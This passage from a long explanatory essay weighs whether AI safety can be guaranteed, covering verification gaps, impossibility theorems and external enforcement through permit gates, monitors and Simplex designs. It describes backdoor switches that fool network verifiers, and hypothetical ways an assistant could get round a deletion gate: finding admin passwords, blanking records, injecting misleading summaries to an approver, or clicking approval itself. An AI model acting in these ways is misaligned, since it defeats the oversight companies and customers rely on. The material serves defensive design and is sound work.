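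Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger range of input changes than necessary, as a safety margin, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify rounding errors. They suggest either computing bounds that account for rounding in the specific software that will run the network, or using networks whose numbers are so coarse that rounding errors can be eliminated.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how much a network could differ from its proof. They took a network that recognised 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly and added a hidden switch. One version of the switch computes

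16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. In common 32-bit arithmetic it is 0, because that arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217 exactly and rounds it down. The switch changed the network's answers when it detected the wrong precision, and accuracy fell to 0.11 percent.

Other versions detected the order of addition. One of them, run with the same software on the same kind of chip, recognised 98.11 percent of the digits when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11 percent when it processed one at a time. A user who tested the network only in batches would not have discovered that it failed on single images.

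Szász and colleagues then gave networks with hidden switches to ten verifier set-ups. All ten detected the switch that depended on batch size but missed the one that detected precision and another that reacted only to a few unusual orders of addition. That last switch never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed failure. Somebody had to plant all these switches, so they matter most to a company that downloads a network from a source it doesn't trust.

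Non-determinism does make a guarantee harder here. If the order of addition can vary, a proof has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is computationally very hard. If the order is fixed and known, they prove that ordinary interval bounds become sound again, provided that the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Repeatable kernels therefore help with verification as well as debugging, because they let a proof describe the computation that will actually run.

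### How much failure is noise

Without a proof about the model, the company has to rely on tests of its behaviour, and it helps to know what kind of failure to expect. An assistant may fail on the same prompts every time or fail here and there at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds separately, in research from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They divided a model's error into a consistent part and a varying part:

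Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. The researchers call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every run and 1 if all of the error comes from variation between runs.

If a model fails a pass-or-fail check with probability p, the squared-error version used for programming tasks gives an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). The two imaginary assistants below each fail in one run out of ten overall.

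| Assistant | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on every prompt in one run out of ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails in every run on one prompt out of ten, and never on the others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

Running each job three times and taking the majority result would reduce the failure rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent for the assistant whose errors vary between runs, but would not reduce it for the assistant whose errors are consistent.

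Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, completed 500 programming tasks, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. On one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because its answers varied so much.

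Their most robust finding is that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions could explain this, since models reason for longer on them. To check, the researchers took the answers to each question separately and compared the longer half with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. (Even so, longer reasoning may simply leave room for a plausible case for more of the possible answers, which would be a feature of the questions as much as of the models.)

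As the Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. When they averaged several answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

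Random sampling causes only part of the variance in this study. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to wording. In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. These networks ran at temperature 0 and the variation came from different starting points, so errors that look like noise can come from a completely deterministic system. Larger networks reduced the consistent part of the error faster than the varying part.

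*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post from February 2026, objects that the word "incoherent" suggests a confused system, while the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" and also almost always right. The post also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results don't support forecasts about far more capable systems. One of the paper's researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and some of the writing had overstated the implications.

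Error-incoherence can be high simply because failures are rare. If the assistant wrongly deletes a record in one run out of a million on every prompt, its error-incoherence is 99.9999 percent. The company therefore can't use the measure to judge whether the assistant is safe, and Hägele and colleagues limit it to tasks with a well-defined right answer. It is more useful for planning tests. Long jobs with many actions need more repeated runs because their failures tend to vary, while consistent failures are easier to find with a wider range of prompts.

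## Checking what the impossibility theorems rule out

A verifier may fail on the company's assistant because the network is too large or because nobody can describe the relevant inputs in numbers. Better tools might remove those obstacles, but several theorems supposedly show that no tool could establish that an AI system is safe, however fast computers become. Most of these theorems rest on mathematics from the 1930s to the 1960s, the core of which is about ordinary programs that make no random choices.

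### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, an opinion piece from November 2026, gives two easy cases. A program that writes out the digits of 10 divided by 2 stops, and one that does the same for 10 divided by 3 never does. A harder case is a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and nobody knows whether this program would stop. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that is still running today could stop tomorrow.

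The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program and any input, and always determines correctly whether that program would stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible. In modern terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written such a program, H.
2. Use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p. D runs H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
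3. If H's answer is "it stops", D runs for ever. If the answer is "it never stops", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs for ever. If H answers that D never stops, D stops.

H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. Neither program makes a random choice, so the result would hold even if every AI system were perfectly repeatable.

Turing's machines have unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of states. Without outside input, it will repeat itself forever if it returns to an earlier state. In principle, one can therefore find out whether its program stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. This is infeasible in practice, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

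### Turning a question about harm into one about halting

Suppose the assistant can also write scripts, which the company's server runs. The company would like a checker that reads any script and determines whether it will ever delete a record. For any program e, somebody could write this script:

1. Run e, without access to the database.
2. If e finishes, delete every record.

The script deletes records if the program e stops, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that was right about every script would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. If e searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, nobody knows whether the script would delete anything.

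Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), replacing deletion with harm to humans. They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every possible machine, whether that machine will harm humans.

Harm is easier to confirm than safety. If a script deletes records on a given input, running it with that input on a copy of the database will eventually reveal the deletion. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe script without sometimes approving a harmful one.

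Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from one kind of harm to nearly any question about what programs do. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions a program performs. If a policy judges programs only by their actions, and forbids some but permits others, then it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can apply it correctly to every program and always finish.

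The proof uses the same trick. If the policy permits a program that does nothing, we can take any forbidden program q and write a script that runs e silently and then behaves like q. The policy forbids this script if e stops and permits it if e doesn't. If the policy forbids doing nothing, the same argument works with a permitted program in place of q.

A small change to the question can avoid the theorem. Whether a script will ever delete a record is undecidable in general, but the company can check whether it deletes one within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps on a copy of the records.

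### When a perfect guard can exist

Amer and colleagues ask what these theorems imply for a guard, a program that inspects a model's output before anyone uses it. Their paper is a preprint, but it builds on long-established results. Its central proof is short enough to check by hand.

In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard receives a prompt and an output, and always finishes with a decision to block or pass the output. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A full generator is a model that can produce any finite string, given the right prompt and seed.

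Their main theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is easy, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists and that we want to know whether the policy forbids some string w:

1. Go through all combinations of prompt and seed until the generator produces w. This search must end, because the generator is full.
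2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
3. If the guard blocks w, the policy forbids it. If the guard passes w, the policy permits it.

This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard. Any guard for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many strings, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections. If the guard is sound, it blocks infinitely many permitted strings.

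Whether the theorem is good or bad news depends on the policy.

| What the policy forbids | Can an algorithm decide it? |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that perform a listed action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
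| Programs that ever perform a listed action | No |
| Messages that lead an ideal follower of instructions to perform a listed action | No |

The follower in the last row carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that people are not like this, so the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

If the assistant can write only commands in a fixed format, the company's policy is decidable, because a program can recognise a delete command and look for a matching approval. The theorem therefore confirms that an exact guard exists. If the assistant can write scripts in a general programming language, no guard can classify all of them correctly from their text, though a monitor could still stop a deletion when a script attempts it.

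### Guards that toss coins

Amer and colleagues prove that a guard can't get round the theorem by making random choices, even though a random test can identify primes with a tiny error rate. If the policy is undecidable, then for every randomised guard there is some output on which it gives the wrong verdict at least half the time.

The guard must finish however its coin tosses land, so the possible sequences of tosses form a finite tree. A program can explore the whole tree and calculate the exact probability that the guard blocks a given output. If the guard were right more than half the time on every output, the program could always be right by giving the more probable verdict. It would then be an exact guard that uses no randomness, which cannot exist.

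Running the guard many times and taking a majority vote would not help with this output. Random choice does not cause the undecidability, and using it does not avoid the problem.

### What the theorem about guards leaves open

A guard could be wrong about infinitely many scripts and still rarely err in use, because the assistant would almost never write those scripts. Amer and colleagues show that, for any distribution of outputs, some finite set contains as much of the probability as we like. Suppose one such set contains 99.9 percent of the probability. A guard that passes the harmless members of the set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in 1,000 times. Someone still has to find out which members are harmless, and no single algorithm can do this for every set.

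A low average error says little about attackers, however. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, they get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

If one job in 1,000 is hostile, one hostile job in ten succeeds, and each success costs the company 10,000 euros, the formula gives a minimum average loss of 1 euro per job. At 1,000 jobs a day, the company would lose at least 1,000 euros a day on average, however well the guard handled other customers. The formula also applies to decidable policies, so undecidability is not the cause of this loss.

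The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a limit on the length of its output. Such a model can produce only finitely many strings, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, and a guard that checks outputs against the list would make no errors. But the list may be impossible to compile. For example, it's easy to write one guard that always blocks the script that searches for an even number, and another that always passes it. One of these guards is correct, but we can't tell which because nobody knows whether the script would delete records.

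In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that safety cannot be verified in general, even on finite hardware. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to show that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware configurations. But there is no upper limit on the size of those configurations. For one machine of known size, whether the system behaves safely is decidable in principle, although checking may take far too long.

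*The Computational Intractability of Filtering for AI Alignment* (Sarah Ball and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computation filtering requires. As Amer and colleagues summarise it, efficient filters need not exist even where exact ones do, given standard assumptions from cryptography. This matters to an operator who wants to protect a large model with a much smaller one that needs less computation. Like the proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, the result shows that hard cases can exist. It does not show that efficient filtering is impossible for every model, or that checking the format of delete commands takes a lot of computation.

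### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

Apostol Vassilev's proof has received more publicity than the others, partly because he works for NIST. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), he considers an operator whose policy forbids infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He assumes only that the AI system works by computation. His theorem is that no such checker can verify every truth related to the forbidden prompts. He infers that, whatever the policy, some prompts will evade it. A journal version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in May 2026, and NIST announced that "conventional security models" can never make AI completely unassailable.

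In the 2025 preprint, the truth that the checker cannot verify has this form:

"Every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n."

Here n is a number of bits. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose that, for every n, the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs, stops at the first verified case and prints that prompt. The program would need to store n, but a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits. For large n, the program would be much shorter than n bits, yet it would print a prompt that the checker had verified no program that short can print. This contradiction shows that the checker can't verify any such statement once n is large enough. Gregory Chaitin developed this form of Gödel's incompleteness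 theorem, which Vassilev cites.

However, a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "delete", a simple text search can catch them all, even though Chaitin's limit still applies to the checker. The theorem as proved in the preprint therefore does not support the conclusion that every policy has some prompt that defeats it. That conclusion is much more plausible for policies about meaning or intent, but Amer and colleagues give a better argument for it there.

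Vassilev also extends his theorem to systems that accept prompts of limited length. This seems to conflict with the point about finite lists, since a length limit makes the number of prompts finite, so the forbidden ones can in principle all be listed. In one of the two cases in his proof, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so the checker is right to reject it. His practical observation is sound, because nobody has the resources to check every prompt that fits into a modern model.

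His advice to operators does not depend on the theorem. Help Net Security reports that he recommends testers keep trying to find harmful prompts before attackers do, and that operators update the guardrails after each discovery and plan to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not show attackers how to find harmful prompts.

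### A safe system that must sometimes answer "don't know"

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. Everything depends on how they define these words:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always decline to answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
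- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system A receives programs and has to determine whether they always stop. Somebody writes a program that runs A on the program's own text, then runs forever if A outputs "it stops" and stops at once if A outputs anything else. If A is safe, it can't output "it stops", because the program would then run forever and the output would be false. So A outputs something else, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can therefore prove that the program stops, but A can never output the correct answer.

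The full proof also covers systems that make random choices. For these systems, the program takes a record of a possible run of A as input and checks whether the record is valid, so the argument covers every run that chance could produce. A safe system has zero probability of solving the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, provided the probabilities are accurate.

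This limits what a safe system can do without making safety impossible. An assistant that answers "don't know" to a puzzle about itself has not deleted any records. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, because a system that fails a single artificial puzzle does not qualify. A different AI system that trusted A could give the same proof as the human. People may face similar puzzles. Alice cannot truthfully assert "Alice will never assert this sentence", though her friends can see that it is true if she never does. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical deployments may rely on looser definitions, which their theorem does not cover.

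### A result that does depend on probability

Yotam Wolf and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to the popular claim that non-determinism rules out safety guarantees. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), they treat a model as a mixture of components, some of which behave badly. Under their assumptions, if a bad component has any weight in the mixture, some prompts make bad behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

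The reason is the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. Let α be the weight of the bad component before the prompt s. Afterwards, the odds of the bad component against the rest are

α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_rest(s)

where the last fraction compares how probable the prompt is under each part of the mixture. If α is one in a million and the fraction reaches a million, the odds are about even. But if α is exactly zero, the odds stay at zero whatever the prompt. Training that makes bad behaviour rare is therefore not enough to escape the theorem, while removing the behaviour completely would be.

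Non-zero probabilities matter here in a way they don't in the theorems based on halting. Even so, setting the temperature to 0 might not solve the problem, because a prompt could still make a bad reply the most probable one. Masking a command does remove it from the possible outputs. Vassilev objects that Wolf and colleagues rely on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice, in particular that a model divides into distinguishable components.

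*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that gives a defender public advice, which an attacker can also read. It proves that there is a fundamental trade-off between helping the defender and keeping the advice public. This result doesn't depend on randomness or undecidability, and a perfectly predictable adviser would face the same trade-off.

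### Building systems that someone can check

Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program, so it leaves open whether someone can prove a fact about one program. Amer and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. The proof required a great deal of work on that particular code.

Developers can also choose to write programs that are easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but point out that one can construct infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations from a finite set already proved to be aligned.

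For example, the company could let the assistant write scripts that use only four operations: look up a record, change a record, request an approval, and delete a record if it has an approval. None of these operations can delete a record without approval, so no sequence of them can either. This argument covers all of the infinitely many scripts the assistant could write, so the company doesn't have to analyse each one.

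The approach works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined, such as "never deletes without approval." "Never gives harmful advice" probably isn't one of them, because a series of individually harmless sentences can add up to harmful advice. The approach also doesn't show how to build a large language model from proven parts, since knowing what each neuron computes reveals little about the whole network.

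If the company can't restrict the language this way, it can use a sound guard that sometimes blocks harmless scripts. For example, the guard could pass only scripts with no loops and no delete command. It would block many useful scripts, but every script it passed would be safe by this standard. Software engineers have long used similar analysis tools that raise false alarms but don't miss the faults they cover.

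Blocking too much can also do harm. A guard that blocks every deletion would satisfy the company's safety property, but the company would soon violate European data protection law, which gives customers a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Amer and colleagues similarly point out that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. Their theorem does not show whether the blocked outputs include anything valuable, so the company has to examine what its guard blocks before it can call the errors harmless.

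### How a theorem from 1953 became news

In early October 2026, Ukrainian news sites reported that scientists had proved safe AI to be impossible. RBC-Ukraine made this claim in the headline of *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), and another outlet titled its story *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"). Both credited research published in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without naming its authors or title.

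That journal published Rice's paper in 1953, and both stories present Rice's theorem as the reason nobody can prove an AI safe. The "research" is therefore probably Rice's paper, which is older than the term "artificial intelligence". The stories also discuss a quantum algorithm from 1996, so they may have drawn on a more recent article, but neither outlet identifies one.

The stories correctly describe Rice's theorem as a limit on checking arbitrary code, but then conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI. That does not follow, for the reasons seL4 illustrates. OpEdNews makes the same mistake. It correctly says that a universal safety checker is impossible, but later describes Turing's argument as leading to "a proof that alignment is impossible".

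The headline about 8 quadrillion years comes from a different problem, finding the shortest route through a number of cities. According to RBC-Ukraine, a computer that tried every route would need 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. But nobody has to try every route, and a problem that is very hard in general can still have a proof for one large case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which the number of possible routes has nearly 99,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a very short route in March 2003, and by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine of the time.

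RBC-Ukraine also warns that checking six safety settings with ten options each would mean testing a million combinations. At one second each, this would take less than 12 days. Real systems have far more combinations, as the story says, but verifiers can cover enormous ranges of inputs without testing them one by one. The story's claim that scientists have given up on mathematical proofs of safety is wrong, since researchers still hold a yearly competition for programs that produce them.

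### When less than complete safety may not be enough

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in a paper that the journalist Claire Berlinski quotes that the problem of controlling highly capable AI is unsolvable. He accepts that developers can make AI safer, but not 100 percent safe, which he calls "not a sufficient level of safety in the domain of existential risk", meaning risk to humanity's survival.

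His argument is partly about the burden of proof. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but that nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved. He thinks society should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI. He doesn't want researchers to give up, because AI can become safer "in proportion to our efforts".

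The comparison with banks and cars does not answer him. OpEdNews notes the common reply that banking software has no explicit guarantee either, and responds that AI failures could be systemic. Banks can correct their errors and learn from them, which would be impossible after human extinction. Small risks also add up, so a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe every year would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one in 1,000 years.

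This arithmetic assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 0.1 percent and halved each year, the total would never exceed 0.2 percent. So the lack of absolute safety does not make catastrophe inevitable. Whether a total risk of 0.2 percent is acceptable depends on one's values, and a person could reasonably say it is not.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and is very worried about it, objected to early claims that safe AI is impossible. Such a claim covers every possible design of a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. The theorems based on the halting problem show only that no method can sort all systems into safe and unsafe. Many systems could still be safe, some of them provably.

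Yampolskiy's case for caution can be made without that claim. A developer with neither a proof nor other strong evidence that a particular powerful system is safe has a reason not to build it if a failure could be irreversible. That reason would be just as good if the system were deterministic and no impossibility theorem had been proved. The stakes are much lower for the company's assistant, especially if the company keeps a backup of its customer records that the assistant cannot reach.

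## Enforcing limits outside the model

The company doesn't need to prove anything about its assistant if it can enforce its deletion rule in the database, which it controls. Whatever the assistant writes, the guarantee then depends on a few ordinary programs and the people who use them.

### A permit for every deletion

Suppose the company takes away the assistant's access to the delete function and puts a small program, the gate, in front of it. A deletion then takes four steps:

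1. The assistant writes a command to delete record 4711.
2. A separate approval program shows the command and the record to an authorised employee.
3. If the employee approves, the approval program adds a permit to a list that no other program can add to. The permit names the action, the record and an expiry time.
4. The gate looks for a permit that matches the command. If it finds one, it crosses the permit off and deletes the record. Otherwise it refuses.

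Engineers usually call such a permit a token, but it has nothing to do with the tokens in which a model writes.

To prove this, let A be the set of records that an authorised employee has approved for deletion so far, and D the set of records that have disappeared. Both sets start empty. A record enters D only if the gate finds a permit for it, and a permit exists only for a record that is already in A. So D is always a subset of A, however long the system runs. Like Dijkstra's proofs, this one covers every choice the machine could make. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds at any temperature, for any prompt, and after the provider replaces the model.

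Some systems give the assistant a secret code as its permit, which the gate checks. A sampled model could then write a valid code by chance. If the code is a random 128-bit number, one guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39. An assistant that made a billion guesses a second for ten years would have about a 10^-21 chance of success. The guarantee is no longer absolute, but the remaining risk is far below any target engineers work to.

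### How the assumptions can fail

The proof assumes that nothing else can delete records, that the gate and the approval program work as described, and that only an authorised employee can approve. Even if all of this is true, the guarantee offers little protection unless the employee reads the requests.

Other routes to the data are easy to overlook. The assistant might find an administrator's password in a configuration file, or write a script that runs on a server with wider access than its own. It could also destroy data using only permitted actions. If it may change records, it can overwrite every field with blanks, which erases the customer's data without a delete command. It can also mark an account as closed, and a nightly clean-up program may then remove it. The company should therefore define the bad event as the loss of a record's contents, and list every program that can cause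 it.

The gate itself can be wrong. If it compares customers' names and ignores record numbers, an approval to delete one J. Meyer's record will let the assistant delete another J. Meyer's. If it checks the permit for record 4711 and then passes on a command for "4711 and all linked records", the assistant can delete a whole family's accounts with one approval. Because the gate is short, the company can review it thoroughly or even prove it correct. But a proof about the program doesn't rule out faults in the hardware that runs it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

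The approver is probably the weakest part. Suppose the assistant requests one wrong deletion a day, and an employee who reads carefully catches 49 out of 50. The company then wrongly deletes a record about once every 50 days. If the employee approves requests without reading them, the company wrongly deletes one a day, and every deletion is still logged as approved. A more reliable assistant may make careless approval more likely, since an employee who has seen 999 correct requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

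The assistant can also mislead the approver. If the approval screen shows the assistant's summary, a customer's email with hidden instructions could make the assistant write "customer confirmed the closure by phone". The screen should show the record and the customer's original message instead. If the employee works in a browser where a model can click and type, the model might press the approval button itself.

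Amer and colleagues warn that adding a human approval step is not enough for responsible oversight. The people responsible need the information, time and authority to challenge what the system does. For the company, this could mean fewer approval requests per employee, a second approver for large deletions, and a 30-day delay before the database permanently erases anything.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

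The gate is a simple monitor, since it inspects an action when the assistant attempts it and can prevent it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- One can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
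- A run that has broken the rule can't make up for it later.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties. The following table applies Schneider's analysis to the assistant.

| Rule | Can a monitor of this kind enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete no record without approval | Yes | The bad step is visible when the assistant attempts it |
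| Send no email after opening a confidential file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the assistant has opened one |
| Reveal nothing about other customers | No | It depends on what the reply would have been if their records had been different |
| Carry out every approved deletion eventually | No | However long the delay, the deletion could still happen |

Schneider describes the monitor for a rule like the email one as a machine with two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file, after which it allows every step except sending. It doesn't need to analyze the contents of the file or the email.

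A company that can't enforce the rule about revealing information can instead enforce a stricter rule that the assistant never sends anything after reading a confidential file. The assistant then can't leak the file by email. But the monitor will also stop harmless emails, and Schneider points out that the extra restrictions can do significant harm.

A deadline turns the last rule in the table into a safety property. When the law gives the company a month to erase a customer's data, any data left after that month is a definite violation. Stopping the assistant would not erase the data, so a monitor that can only stop the assistant cannot enforce the deadline. Schneider notes that monitors of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties.

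Several monitors can run at once and together enforce all of their rules, so the company can add narrow rules one at a time. Schneider connects such rules with the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. An operating system's permissions are usually too coarse for this. They might either allow or forbid the assistant to change customer records, while a rule written for the application can let it change only the address of the customer in the current conversation. That rule would also prevent the assistant from overwriting records with blanks.

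### Named actions and meanings

Schneider's conditions do not establish whether a program can compute the monitor's decisions. Amer and colleagues answer this question with a counterpart to their theorem about guards. They describe a policy as a set of forbidden sequences of actions, where adding more actions to a forbidden sequence never makes it permitted. A monitor is exact if it stops a program just before its sequence of actions becomes forbidden, and at no other time. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden.

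If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to compare the next action with the list. The monitor can therefore handle the scripts that defeat a guard, which run an arbitrary program e and then delete every record. It lets e run for any length of time and blocks the deletion if the script reaches it. This works only if the monitor can see and stop every action.

The result changes when the harm depends on what a message means. Suppose the forbidden event is sending a forbidden message w. The sequence "write w, then send" is forbidden exactly when w is, so an exact monitor would have to decide, for every message, whether the policy forbids it. If no algorithm can do that, no exact monitor exists. Watching the program while it runs doesn't help, because sending is an ordinary action and only the text makes it harmful.

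When a message does harm by causing a later action, the company may be able to monitor that action. If the assistant emails a colleague a script that deletes records, and the colleague runs it, the gate will check the script's delete command like any other. For this reason, Amer and colleagues would rather check an agent's actions at the point of execution than try to predict harm from the text of its requests.

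### Handing control to something simpler

The gate can refuse because leaving a record in place is safe for the moment. But refusing the next steering command in a fast-moving car would be dangerous. Control engineers handle such cases with Simplex, an arrangement that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

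For example, a neural network drives a warehouse truck towards a wall. The simple controller does nothing except brake. Let v be the truck's speed, a its greatest possible acceleration, b the deceleration its brakes can be relied on to give, and τ the time between checks. The monitor leaves the network in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the farthest the truck can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 1.5 and a check every tenth of a second, the limit is about 1.68 metres.

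If the truck is farther away than that, it can still stop at the next check, whatever the network does in the meantime. If it is closer, the simple controller brakes at once, and the previous check ensured that it has enough room to stop. So a truck that starts with enough room never hits the wall. The proof holds whether the network is deterministic, random or controlled by an attacker.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designs of this general type, which tolerate faults in AI components instead of trying to rule them out. With suitable guards around its AI components, a system can have strong assurance even though its engineers assume very little about those components.

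Perception is often the difficult part. The truck's monitor needs the distance to the wall, which a simple laser sensor can measure. A car's monitor has to recognise cyclists and road works, which may require machine learning, the kind of component the design was meant to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding such a monitor with layers of simpler or differently built systems, ending with a conventional one that engineers can fully assure. They accept that the AI components themselves will still need careful work.

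The simple controller for the company's assistant could be a web form with fixed choices or a queue for human staff. The monitor would switch a customer to it after, say, three refused commands in one conversation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their scheme has three parts:

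- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. The company's gate is a very small example of this scheme. Its world model covers the database, the user accounts and the employees, the specification is one sentence, and the proof takes a paragraph.

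The world model for the gate allows employees to approve or refuse any request at any time, and the proof covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour in general this way, and call it non-determinism in the computer scientists' sense, without probabilities. So a proof can use non-determinism deliberately, to avoid relying on a prediction of what people will do that might be wrong.

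"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Forbidding only advice that the system believes to be harmful would require reading the model's beliefs, which nobody can do reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm closely once a capable system starts to optimise for it.

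#### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Proofs work on systems whose rules are completely specified. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and that even if they did, it would be hard to get software accurate enough data about the real world.

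Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to the three-part scheme in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which starts from a list of concerns.

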